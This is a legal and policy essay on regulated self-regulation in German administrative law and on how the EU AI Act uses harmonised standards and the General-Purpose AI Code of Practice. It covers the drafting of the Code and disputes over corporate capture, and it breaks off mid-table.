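# Regulated self-regulation and the EU's codes of practice for AI

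## What is regulated self-regulation, and when does it work?

Regulated self-regulation (*regulierte Selbstregulierung*) is a concept from German administrative law. It describes arrangements in which private actors write the rules for their own field, or check that others follow them, within a legal framework that the state sets up so that this work serves the public. German lawyers have applied the concept to broadcasting, telecommunications, the environment and data protection. The EU's 2024 AI Act relies on similar instruments.

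Regulated self-regulation responds to a problem in fast-changing industries. Companies know far more about their products than any ministry does, and the products may change before officials have learned enough to write detailed rules. This is a reason to let the industry write the rules. But a company that writes its own rules has little reason to protect outsiders, and it has a reason not to when protection costs money.

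*Regulierte Selbstregulierung als Form modernen Regierens* (Schulz and Held 2002), a study for the German government's commissioner for culture and media, compares three ways for a state to pursue a goal. Under command and control, the state sets rules for companies and checks for itself whether they obey. Under self-regulation, the state stays out because it assumes that private actors will reach the goal on their own, for instance by agreeing on a code of conduct. Regulated self-regulation mixes the two. Schulz and Held define it as self-regulation that fits into a frame set by the state or rests on a legal basis. Private bodies may make and enforce the rules, or only enforce rules the state has made.

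They give four reasons not to rely on command and control alone. Companies have good reason to evade or fight rules that ignore their interests. The state also knows too little, and its advantage over everyone else in force does not extend to knowledge. Companies can move to countries with softer rules, and no statute can compel initiative or a sense of responsibility.

Regulated self-regulation still needs the threat of sanctions. Schulz and Held draw on the work of Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, who treat regulation as a game between regulator and company and argue that a cooperative approach succeeds more often when the regulator has heavy sanctions in reserve. Preferably, the regulator should have several sanctions of differing severity.

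Schulz and Held credit Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem, a Hamburg law professor who later sat on Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, with bringing the term into German legal debate in the mid-1990s. The term reflects a changed view of the state's role. German lawyers speak of a guarantor state (*Gewährleistungsstaat*) when the state no longer provides a service such as telephone lines itself but makes sure that private companies do. The state remains responsible for the service, so it has to step in if the companies fail.

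### Hoffmann-Riem's definitions

Hoffmann-Riem classifies rulemaking by who takes part in it and whom the rules reach. Companies or individuals may make rules for their own conduct. When people who didn't help draft the rules also accept them, as happens with many technical standards, he calls it societal self-regulation. The state has no part in this, but those who break a rule may still lose business partners.

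When public and private actors make rules together, he calls this hybrid regulation, or co-regulation. One of his examples is the German insurance industry's data protection code, which the insurers' association drew up with the data protection authorities and the federation of consumer organisations.

Hoffmann-Riem discusses separately the commitments that companies make to avoid sanctions. For example, when a competition authority opens proceedings against an internet company, the company may offer to change some of its practices, and perhaps also to pay, if the authority closes the case. The authority avoids a difficult burden of proof and a possible lawsuit, and the company helps word its own obligations. He worries that a company that expects to settle the same way may push its market power as far as it can, since it has no severe penalty to fear.

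Regulated self-regulation, in his sense, means that the state trusts private actors to solve a problem with a fair degree of autonomy but uses law to make them respect public purposes. The state can do this by imposing requirements, offering incentives or setting up organisations. He even counts competition law, because it keeps markets working.

Codes of conduct under Article 40 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, show how regulated self-regulation works. The article lists topics on which trade associations can specify what the regulation means for their members, but no association has to write a code. An association that wants official approval submits a draft to the supervisory authority, which gives an opinion on whether the draft is compatible with the regulation and approves it if it contains sufficient safeguards. A code that covers several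 member states goes through a further European procedure, after which the European Commission can declare it generally valid throughout the EU. Under Article 41, accredited bodies can monitor whether companies comply with a code.

The insurers' code differed in that the authorities helped to draft it. Scholars disagree about how much that difference matters. Petra Buck-Heeb, a professor of business law in Hannover, reports in her chapter on German terminology in Baum, Bälz and Dernauer's *Self-regulation in Private Law in Japan and Germany* (2018) that some scholars treat co-regulation as one form of regulated self-regulation. Others distinguish the two because in co-regulation the state and the private parties cooperate as equals, whereas in regulated self-regulation the private parties act and the state supervises. The distinction matters in practice because an authority that helped to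 write a code will later be judging its own work.

### How old is the idea?

Even the origin of the term is contested. Collin (2016), in *« Autorégulation sociétale » et « autorégulation régulée »*, credits the legal theorist Gunther Teubner, among others, with introducing it in the 1980s as a name for indirect control through law, and says it reached public law in the 1990s. This is broadly consistent with Hoffmann-Riem's role, if one reads him as having brought the term into administrative law.

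The larger disagreement is about the practice. At a symposium for Hoffmann-Riem's sixtieth birthday, the constitutional lawyer Dieter Grimm looked for forerunners in the history of the constitutional state and had trouble finding any (Grimm 2001, *Regulierte Selbstregulierung als Steuerungskonzept des Gewährleistungsstaates*). In his account, the absolutist prince claimed to know the common good and commanded his subjects accordingly. The liberal constitutional state instead expected the common good to emerge from free individuals pursuing their own interests. Guilds and universities did run many of their own affairs under the princes, but Grimm prefers to call that self-administration, because most of them followed inherited patterns that nobody thought open to change.

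Collin finds this scheme too rigid. It includes cooperation between state and society only from the modern welfare state onwards, so it misses private organisations that were handling public business earlier. He calls the nineteenth century the century of regulated self-regulation, though he admits this exaggerates a little. His examples include infrastructure, poor relief and the management of natural resources. His separate study of the German Empire, *Durch Zwang zur Freiheit?*, adds the advisory boards, chambers and cooperatives through which businesses carried out public duties under public law.

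How old regulated self-regulation is depends on how it is defined. *Regulated self-regulation from a legal historical perspective* (Collin and Duve, 2015) includes any social self-organisation that also serves public purposes and sits within a state framework, which was common in the nineteenth century. Grimm was looking for a technique that governments used deliberately in response to the failures of command and control, and that is harder to find before those failures became a topic of discussion. Collin seems to be right that the practice is old, but the theory is recent, as is most of the effort to find out whether it works.

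### The German record

Buck-Heeb wanted to open her chapter with some success stories but found the opposite. She reports three cases in which voluntary rules failed and binding law replaced them.

The first concerns bank accounts. The joint committee of the German banking associations made a commitment that everyone in Germany should be able to get a current account, and asked its members to act on it. Only a few did. Since June 2016 a statute has given every consumer the right to a basic account, whatever their credit status. It implements an EU directive, whose preamble describes similar disappointments at European level: a banking initiative on transparent fees ended without agreement, and banks applied their non-binding principles for switching accounts unevenly, with poor results.

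The other two cases come from the German Corporate Governance Code, in which a government-appointed commission makes recommendations to listed companies. From 2010 the code called for more diversity on supervisory boards, above all for more women, and in 2011 industry made its own commitment, but the number of women did not rise significantly. Parliament then required large listed companies to give women at least 30 per cent of the seats, with a harsh sanction for those that fall short. The code's rules on executive pay had no effect. In 2009 Parliament legally required supervisory boards to keep pay in reasonable proportion to a manager's duties and performance and to the state of the company.

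| Matter | Private or voluntary rule | Binding law that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Bank accounts for everyone | Commitment by the banking associations | Right to a basic account, 2016 |
| Women on supervisory boards | Governance code (2010) and industry commitment (2011) | Minimum share of 30 per cent |
| Executive pay | Governance code | Duty to keep pay proportionate, 2009 |

The banks' promise was self-regulation with hardly any state framework. The governance code is closer to regulated self-regulation, because the state appointed the drafters and the law obliges companies to declare whether they follow the recommendations, but companies were still free not to follow them. In all three cases, the people who stood to gain from the rule had no say in whether companies followed it, and a company that ignored it lost little.

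These cases could be read more charitably, since the theory expects the state to step in when private rules fail, and the German state did. But the prospect of a law is supposed to make companies act beforehand, and evidently too few did. Three cases are also not a representative sample. Buck-Heeb did find working examples in internet governance and accounting, though these are transnational, and most of their rulemakers are outside Germany.

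Regulated self-regulation has worked better for protecting minors in the media. In 2003 a treaty between the German states introduced it in broadcasting and online media. Industry bodies such as the television industry's Freiwillige Selbstkontrolle Fernsehen already reviewed programmes, but they had little legal standing. The treaty allowed the authorities to recognise them, largely on the model of film classification.

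Recognition is valuable because it gives companies a good deal of legal certainty. Under the design that Schulz and Held had described a year earlier, a company that follows a certified body's decision can invoke it against the regulator, which may override it only in certain cases, such as a glaring misjudgement or a breach of procedure. The treaty gives much the same protection to a broadcaster that submits a programme for review.

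Because the approach was new, the federal government and the states planned an outside evaluation from the start, according to the Hans-Bredow-Institut's *Analyse des Jugendmedienschutzsystems* (2007). The institute, a media research centre in Hamburg, carried out the evaluation and concluded that regulated self-regulation had proved itself in this field but could be improved. The main weakness was that some companies with extensive online offerings were holding back from joining. The evaluators considered sufficient incentives to join a basic condition of the whole system.

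Bringing computer games into the age-rating system that Germany used for cinemas made control of their distribution more effective, according to a summary published by the European Audiovisual Observatory. But the German rating symbol was harder for the public to recognise because it had to compete with a European one.

The favourable verdict should be discounted somewhat. Wolfgang Schulz directed the evaluation team (Brunn, Dreyer and colleagues, 2007), which included Thorsten Held, and the two had recommended regulated self-regulation in 2002 and named youth protection as a promising field for it. The team's criticism of low participation is more credible than its praise for the same reason. The evaluation was also done before most children carried a smartphone.

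### Conditions for success

The Hans-Bredow-Institut itself warned in a later statement that the conditions under which the approach delivers its supposed advantages are many and complex. The most usable list is still the "toolbox" in Schulz and Held's study. They built it from theory, from country studies (Australia in most detail, then Malaysia, Britain, Canada and the United States) and from interviews with experts. They did not measure whether companies in those countries kept to the rules, so the list is informed judgement more than tested fact. Condensed, it comes to this:

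1. **Suitable goal.** The matter is not so fundamental that the public expects the state itself to set the rule.
2. **Overlapping interests.** The companies want at least some of the same things.
3. **A real obstacle to direct regulation**, such as rapid change, missing information or a legal limit on what the state may do.
4. **Incentives.** Companies gain something by taking part.
5. **Approval.** A public authority examines the private rules, or the body that makes them, against requirements in the law.
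6. **Sanctions.** Breaking the rules has consequences, and these can escalate.
7. **A credible fallback.** The state can replace failed rules or regulate a defector directly, and companies believe that it would.
8. **Access for outsiders.** Affected groups can take part, users can complain, and the public can see drafts and results.
9. **Review.** Someone evaluates the arrangement regularly, and approval may lapse after a set time.

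The banks' promise fails on at least incentives, sanctions and approval. Youth protection does better on most points. Its known weakness is that some companies stayed out because they had too little incentive to join.

Overlapping interests are one of the conditions partly because Australian telecommunications companies could not regulate among themselves how their networks would connect, which observers blamed on their opposed interests. An existing habit of cooperation also helps, but Schulz and Held did not make it a requirement, since Australian internet providers cooperated although the state had hardly regulated them before. Schulz and Held count the lack of effective sanctions as a deadly sin of self-regulation.

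American hospitals show why approval at the outset is not enough. Hospitals that wanted to treat patients under Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, could prove that they met the conditions by getting accreditation from a private commission financed by health care associations. At first the government accepted this accreditation without reservation. The responsible federal agency did not gain powers to check the commission until the 1970s and 1980s. It can do so by inspecting accredited hospitals itself. Such evaluation was rare in the countries that Schulz and Held studied.

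The conditions also conflict with one another. Private bodies need time to gain experience, but a fallback that stays unused for too long stops being a threat. Publicity lets outsiders monitor compliance, but it can also stop companies from speaking frankly. Relying on user complaints takes few resources, but it fails when users cannot see the breach. For example, television viewers cannot tell whether somebody paid a journalist for a comment.

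The hardest of these trade-offs is how close the regulator should be to industry. Officials who sit in on working groups can mediate and learn a great deal, but they may also come to side with the industry. This is one route to regulatory capture, in which rules or their enforcement shift towards the interests of those being regulated. Ayres and Braithwaite propose bringing in third parties such as public interest groups, but caution that no single group should become too powerful. Schulz and Held give no general rule for the right distance and leave it to be decided field by field.

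### Hoffmann-Riem's doubt

A fallback is credible only if the state is stronger than the companies it regulates. Hoffmann-Riem came to doubt that this was true for the large technology firms. Writing about digital platforms some twenty-five years after he brought the term into German debate, he concluded that regulating self-regulation had so far not broken up the great asymmetries of power in the field, or even secured a fair balance of interests. He doubted that the companies' own rules came close to the protection the rule of law would demand. Effective legal requirements for transparency and oversight were also missing.

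Hoffmann-Riem's reasons concern the power of platforms to make rules. He draws on the legal scholar Heike Schweitzer, who describes platforms as private legislators. eBay, for example, sets rules for how its users conclude contracts with one another, and Airbnb regulates the terms on which guests can cancel. Platforms build many of these rules into the design of their software, and neither users nor parliaments get to debate them beforehand. Hoffmann-Riem speaks of "governance without government" and thinks that, in several respects, the largest firms have more influence over society than democratic states do. He still welcomed the EU's regulations on digital markets and digital services, which were drafts at the time, but thought they left important parts of the problem unaddressed.

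## How does the EU AI Act use private rulemaking?

The AI Act states many of its duties in very few words. For example, a company that sells software for sorting job applications must make it appropriately accurate, but the Act sets no figure. The duties are similarly open for the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, which can perform many kinds of task. The provider, meaning the company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market, must assess and mitigate its "systemic risks", the Act's term for the large-scale dangers it may create. The Act does not specify which tests the provider must run or how much risk may remain.

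Open duties make sense for AI, as in other industries, because the technology changes fast and companies know more about it than regulators do. They also let authorities respond to a new problem without waiting for Parliament to amend the law. With general-purpose models, lawmakers were also short of time and experience. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no rules for them, and Parliament and the member states added them in a hurry after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

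The drawback is that whoever fills in the detail decides how strict the duty is. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that giving providers wide discretion and letting industry help write standards could weaken the limits on AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human supervision. They consider the Act's method arguably suitable for conventional AI, but it assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, which they doubt is true of agents.

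The Act relies mainly on harmonised standards and codes of practice to supply the detail.

### Harmonised standards

Since the 1980s, EU product laws have set essential requirements for goods such as toys and left standards bodies to work out the technical details. The AI Act applies this method to "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* web page lists examples including software that sorts CVs, credit scoring that can deny someone a loan, and AI in robot-assisted surgery.

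The Commission starts the process with a formal request. In May 2023 it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Their joint committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts. The national bodies comment on them and vote on the final text. The Commission then checks the finished standard against its request and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

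That publication gives the standard its legal force. A company that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities must treat it as complying with the duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Companies may choose their own technical solution, but then they must prove that it satisfies the law. Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law, points out in Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025) that the extra cost and administrative work usually lead companies to follow the standard. Providers of some biometric systems have another reason to follow the standards, because doing so lets them assess their own product instead of paying an outside body.

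The AI standards are badly late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. The first AI standard to reach the Official Journal is EN 18286. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), the Commission announced the reference on 19 October 2026. The standard covers quality management, or how a provider organises and controls its work. A company that follows it is presumed to meet the Act's quality management requirements, but there is still no harmonised standard for how accurate or robust its system must be. The other standards were still in development in October.

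Parliament and the member states responded in July 2026 by postponing the duties through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act. The rules for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. The rules for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. European Parliament Research lists the missing standards among the reasons for the change.

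The Commission originally wanted the high-risk rules to start once standards and other guidance were available, with these later dates as a backstop. That would have given slow drafters some control over when the law took effect. Fixed dates avoid this, although the drafters' delay has already given companies at least an extra year.

If the standards bodies fail to deliver, the Act allows the Commission to adopt its own "common specifications" as a fallback. Schulz and Held argued that a fallback only disciplines private rulemakers if they expect the state to use it. In this case, the legislature gave the standards bodies more time. That may have been sensible, since the Commission would have had to master the same technical questions, but it won't have made the threat of common specifications more credible.

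### Are standards law?

The EU's Court of Justice has had to decide the legal status of these privately written texts. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder had bought crushed rock for a youth centre in Dublin. The rock contained pyrite, which swelled and damaged the building, and the dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such rock. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice to interpret the standard, which raised the question of whether the Court had jurisdiction to interpret a document written by a private association.

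The Court held that it did, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Official Journal publishes its reference. The judges cited the Commission's role in requesting and supervising the standard and the legal effects of publication. Hoffmann-Riem (2022) similarly argues in general terms, in *Recht im Sog der digitalen Transformation*, that a private standard moves into the sphere of state law when state law recognises it as authoritative.

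In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing the copyright of the standards bodies, which charge for their texts. The Court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure, since people must be able to find out what the law requires of them and others.

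These rulings partly answer the question of who is responsible for privately written rules. Courts can interpret a standard and the public can ask to read it, but neither ruling gives outsiders a seat on the committee or access to its discussions. On 27 November 2026, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

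### Codes of practice

General-purpose models have no harmonised standard, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested one. The Act provides codes of practice for use until a standard exists.

Codes of practice entered the negotiations late. The member states had wanted to extend the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems through a later Commission act, while Parliament had wanted specific duties in the statute, and neither had proposed codes. The codes seem to go back to an informal paper of November 2023, in which France, Germany and Italy opposed "un-tested norms" for the models and called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The three governments proposed no sanctions at first, but would have let the EU add them later if companies broke the codes.

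The final Act's form of "mandatory self-regulation" combines binding duties with a voluntary code. Article 53 sets out the duties for all general-purpose models, and Article 55 adds duties for those with systemic risk. A provider that doesn't follow an approved code must show the Commission that it complies with these duties by "alternative adequate means".

Article 56 only outlines how a code is drawn up. The AI Office, part of the Commission, encourages and facilitates the drafting. It may invite providers and national authorities to take part, and civil society groups, academics and independent experts may support the work. The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then assess whether the code covers the Act's obligations. They published a favourable assessment of the first code, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, in August 2025, a few weeks after the code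 came out.

If a code isn't ready in time, or the AI Office finds it inadequate, the Commission may impose common rules by implementing act, a binding decision that fills in the detail of a statute. This gives companies a reason to cooperate, because rules that the Commission writes alone may suit them less.

As passed in 2024, Article 56 also lets the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The GDPR uses the same phrase for codes of conduct, but its effect in the AI Act is unclear. General validity might make the code the only accepted way to comply, even for companies that never signed it. A voluntary code would then be effectively compulsory, so the Commission would have good reason to wait until the code had been shown to work in practice.

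A second code covers the marking of AI-generated content, such as deepfakes, under Article 50. The Article's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but some providers whose content generators were on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. COBALT's *digital omnibus on ai* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that a voluntary code and Commission guidelines now exist to help companies meet Article 50's transparency duties.

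### What does a company gain by following the Code?

Lawyers disagree about the legal effect of an approved code. Ebers holds that approval by implementing act gives companies that comply with the code a presumption of conformity, much as a harmonised standard would. European Parliament Research states that only harmonised standards can provide this presumption. On this view, following a code merely helps a company demonstrate compliance, and the Commission remains free to judge each case on all the evidence.

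The difference matters when a provider and the AI Office disagree. Suppose a provider has followed every measure in the Code, but the AI Office thinks its model could still help criminals carry out a serious cyberattack. If there is a presumption, the AI Office has to prove that the provider broke the law despite following the Code. Without one, the provider's adherence is only useful evidence in its favour.

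The wording of the Act favours the weaker effect. Ebers relies on the second sentence of Article 53(4) and the matching sentence in Article 55(2), but both attach the presumption to European harmonised standards. In each article, the preceding sentence allows providers to rely on codes to demonstrate compliance until a standard is published. If the legislature had wanted codes and standards to have the same effect, it could have named both in the presumption.

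Ebers also makes a stronger argument. He expects the Code, whatever its formal status, to shape how the Commission interprets and enforces the duties, and he has little doubt that the Court of Justice would treat an approved code as part of EU law. The Code would then have to comply with the rule of law. He objected that the third draft went beyond the Act, for instance by requiring outside evaluators to assess a model with systemic risk before its release. An implementing act may not add duties to a statute, so in his view the Commission could not lawfully have approved that draft unchanged.

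It is uncertain whether the Court would agree with him. In *James Elliott* the judges relied partly on the legal effects of publication in the Official Journal, above all the presumption of conformity, which the Code probably lacks. But the Commission was more involved in drafting the Code than it usually is in drafting a standard. The objection about additional duties is less serious while companies can refuse to sign, but it would become much stronger if the Commission gave the Code general validity.

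Even the weaker effect has some value for signatories. The Commission has announced that it will focus on whether they keep their commitments, and that non-signatories may receive more requests for information. It may also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

| | Harmonised standard | Code of practice under Article 56 |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | Commission, by formal request | AI Office, by inviting participants |
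| Who drafts it | CEN and CENELEC's joint committee | Independent experts, in the case of the first code |
| Public check | Commission, before it publishes the reference | AI Office and AI Board |
| Effect for a company that follows it | Presumption of conformity | Help in demonstrating compliance; a presumption after approval, according to Ebers |
| Fallback | Common specifications | Common rules |

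### From Article 55 to a company's own rules

Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it does not specify who within the company should be responsible.

Under Commitment 8 of the Code's safety and security chapter, signatories must define and allocate four responsibilities. Risk oversight means supervising how the company deals with systemic risk, which suits a committee of the board. Risk ownership lies with the people who manage the risks, such as the executives in charge of research or products. Support and monitoring falls to others, such as a chief risk officer and their staff. Risk assurance means checking whether the whole arrangement is adequate and reporting the result to the board or another independent body. Internal auditors or an outside firm could do this.

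The commitment also requires the company to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power for the work. The company must also promote a healthy "risk culture" so that they take a reasoned and balanced approach.

Each signatory must then write the next layer of rules itself, in a Safety and Security Framework that sets out how it manages systemic risk and how it has divided the four responsibilities. Two companies can therefore keep the same commitment in different ways. For instance, one might give risk ownership to its head of research and another to the leaders of its product teams.

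This is flexible, but it can leave a company unsure what would count as enough. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) addresses how to interpret Commitment 8. It concentrates on the four responsibilities because they most need clarification, and offers a detailed checklist based on legal analysis and on practice in other safety-critical industries. So the Code, which exists to make the Act more specific, itself needed explaining little more than a year after publication. That is common enough in law, but it means the real content of the duty may end up in documents that neither the legislature nor the Code's drafters wrote.

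### Where the instruments fit

Harmonised standards are fairly close to regulated self-regulation. Private bodies write them with considerable autonomy, and the EU sets the framework through its requests, legal requirements and control over publication in the Official Journal.

Hoffmann-Riem's categories leave some doubt about how to classify harmonised standards. His hybrid type also includes private rules whose relevance a state body helps to determine. One of his examples is German IT security law, under which operators of critical infrastructure and their associations may propose security standards, and a federal office examines whether these are suitable. Harmonised standards could count as hybrid on the same grounds. But he classes the GDPR's codes of conduct, which an authority also examines, as regulated self-regulation. The boundary is blurred, but harmonised standards resemble the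 GDPR codes closely enough to be classed with them.

The Code of Practice fits the idea of self-regulation less well. The AI Office organised the process and appointed the experts who wrote the text, while providers only commented on drafts and attended workshops. Co-regulation is a closer description, because public and private actors both took part, but it is still inexact, because the experts represented neither the state nor the companies. By contrast, the German insurers' association helped write the insurers' data protection code.

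The frameworks that companies write for themselves, one level below the Code, are regulated self-regulation in the full sense. Each company chooses its own rules, but the Act and the Code specify what those rules must achieve.

The draft AI Act that Hoffmann-Riem discussed in 2021 contained none of these provisions for general-purpose models. Its codes were voluntary and covered AI systems that were not high-risk. He read them as a sign that the Commission wanted to keep the way open for self-regulation. He reported other lawyers' criticism that companies could assess the conformity of their own products without outside control. He was also concerned that the draft drew on product liability law, which was made chiefly for physical goods and might suit software poorly. He thought AI was developing so fast that the draft might soon prove insufficient and require new regulatory concepts, which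 would not be easy to develop. ChatGPT appeared a year later, and the EU responded in part with codes of practice.

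## Who wrote the rules, and did the companies capture them?

Thirteen independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, but it could take effect only if companies signed it and the AI Office and the AI Board judged it adequate. The companies and both bodies therefore had some influence over the text.

One of the thirteen, a law professor who co-chaired the working group on copyright, has since published a detailed account of the drafting. He knows the process from the inside, but he is also assessing his own work. All the chairs signed a declaration that forbids them to reveal details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval.

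### Ten months of drafting

The Act required a code by 2 May 2025, nine months after the Act entered into force. The AI Office held a public consultation in the summer of 2024 and received 427 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting at the end of September.

The experts published drafts in November, December and March, and finished the Code on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. They received four rounds of written and oral feedback. The text grew from 36 pages in the first draft to 66 in the second, and the third draft had separate sections for transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The AI Office had planned to appoint one chair to coordinate all the working groups but never did, and their work diverged. The two law professors in charge of copyright wrote dense legal prose, while the safety section of the third draft included drawings and a glossary.

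### Who could influence the text?

The AI Office controlled the process. It chose the experts, decided who could take part, ran the consultations and gave legal advice on the drafts. It also kept one sensitive subject for itself, the summary of training data that providers must publish. The Act lists this summary among the subjects for a code, but the AI Office wrote the template in-house, after presenting its early ideas to the participants once and inviting written comments. Every provider has to use the template, whether or not it signs the Code.

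Unpaid experts chaired the working groups and wrote the drafts. Most worked at institutions outside the EU, including Stanford, Oxford, Cambridge and universities in Montréal and Ottawa. Only the copyright chairs were lawyers. The chairs did not need the participants' consent, and according to the copyright co-chair, they adopted rules that some or even most stakeholders rejected. The AI Office did not welcome everything the chairs wrote either.

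Providers met the chairs in dedicated workshops. Everyone else, including rights groups, authors, academics and smaller companies, could send written comments, ask the chairs for separate meetings, and attend four plenary sessions, where few people got to speak.

The member states played little part in drafting the code, although the idea for it seems to have come from three of them. The AI Board set up its steering group on general-purpose models only at the end of 2024, when the drafting was well under way, and no national authority was operating before the drafting ended. The European Parliament had more contact with the drafters, who met its working group on the AI Act in every round even though Article 56 gives Parliament no role.

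### Who answers for the Code?

The copyright co-chair concludes that responsibility for the Code is spread across several groups. The experts drafted it, the companies signed it and the public bodies approved it, but nobody controlled all three steps or held a formal vote. He still considers the Code's legitimacy relatively solid because so many groups supported it, and he gives most weight to the favourable assessments by the Commission and the AI Board.

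Those assessments may deserve less weight than he gives them, because the authorities were judging a compromise they had helped to reach. By his own account, the final text already reflected the "red lines" of all the key actors, since otherwise the companies could not have signed it and the authorities could not have approved it within three weeks.

A dispute about energy shows what diffuse responsibility means in practice. The Act requires providers to keep up-to-date information on the energy their models consume. A member of the European Parliament complained that the Code seems to exempt them in certain circumstances, and asked the Commission to have it amended. The Commission answered that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman,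 opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to explain why it could not assess individual parts. She closed the inquiry in October 2026 and encouraged the Commission to meet the Act's aims on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

Martin Ebers criticised the procedure on Verfassungsblog in April 2025, while the experts were still drafting the Code. He wrote that standards bodies have to follow an EU regulation on standardisation, but the Code's drafters had only the vague wording of Article 56. In his view, the process lacked structured rules, transparency and democratic safeguards. He also objected that academics were leading the work, many of them without experience in law or standardisation.

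Ebers overstated his case by writing that Parliament had no input, but his main point holds. The Act mentions independent experts only among the groups that "may support the process". It does not provide for chairs who write the text, or set out how to choose them or what they must do with the comments they receive.

His objection that the third draft went beyond the Act concerned more than outside evaluators. On evaluation, the Act calls only for adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Ebers also objected to two copyright duties:

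- Developers had to make reasonable efforts to find out whether protected works in their data came from a crawler that obeys robots.txt, the file in which website owners state what crawlers may collect.
- Providers had to reduce the risk that products built on their models would repeatedly reproduce protected works.

The experts kept two of these three duties in some form. In Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the lawyer Gustavo Gil Gasiola reports that the final Code still requires providers to allow external evaluators, a requirement he calls controversial, and to have safeguards against output that infringes copyright. He does not mention the check on crawlers in his summary, so the experts seem to have dropped it.

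Whether the Code's measures on external evaluation go beyond the Act is a close question. The Act's preamble mentions independent external testing as an option where appropriate, and the Code makes it close to a rule. The final Code describes itself as guidance that creates no new obligations, according to *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss. The Code's measures could still go beyond the Act despite that disclaimer.

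From the early drafts, companies wanted the Code to add nothing to the Act's explicit requirements, while civil society groups wanted it to make outside assessments mandatory. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an analysis from early 2025, proposes a compromise in which the Code could contain more ambitious commitments but the Commission would not enforce them like legal duties. That would answer Ebers's objection, but it would also make it much easier for companies to avoid outside evaluation.

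### Did the companies get better access?

Complaints about capture tend to combine three claims: that the companies had privileged access, that they got the text changed, and that the changes harmed the public. The evidence is strongest for privileged access.

*Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the campaign group LobbyControl, describes how the drafting looked to those outside the provider workshops. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, so it isn't a neutral observer. By its account, fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the reported list of workshop invitees, while some 350 other organisations had no access to the workshops. Sources said they never received the minutes the organisers had promised.

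In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions beforehand through an online tool and voted on them. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular, though sources said it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write comments. Civil society groups got their own workshop after the third draft. One participant said the organisers told them then that only minor changes were still possible.

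In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed the model developers. They did in number, but not in time spent with the people writing the text.

Access seems to have become less equal towards the end of the drafting. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) write that a few leading US companies had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. Nemitz was a senior Commission official until that year. Their article is an opinion piece, and the claim about access to the text is harder to check than the existence of the workshops, which nobody disputes.

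The Commission also hired three consultancies to help with the drafting, Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, all of which had business ties to large technology companies. Wavestone had helped French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot and won a Microsoft partner award while it was working for the AI Office. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments, which could have affected what the chairs read. But Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported in June 2025 that campaigners would take the matter to the Ombudsman.

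Article 56(3) supports treating providers differently, since it gives them a fuller part in the drafting than civil society groups. The copyright co-chair adds that only providers have to obey the rules and can sign the Code, and that they know the technology and its limits best. These are good reasons for the chairs to spend more time with the companies. They do not explain why other participants could not read the minutes, and they would not justify showing companies a text that nobody else could see.

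According to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), some civil society groups accused the AI Office of favouring US companies, while others praised how many groups could take part but found the work too fast and too technical to follow. Even an open process favours organisations that can pay several people to follow it, and many civil society groups had one or two people for the whole Code.

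### Did the companies change the text?

Several provisions moved towards the companies' position between the second and third drafts. The final version did not always continue in that direction.

| Provision | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Systemic risk that providers must assess | Optional, unless foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities | Not among the default systemic risks |
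| Copyright in other people's datasets | Due diligence | Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information | Apparently dropped |
| Output that infringes copyright | Ban on infringing uses | Reasonable efforts to reduce the risk, and a ban in the terms of use | Appropriate technical safeguards, and a ban in the terms of use |

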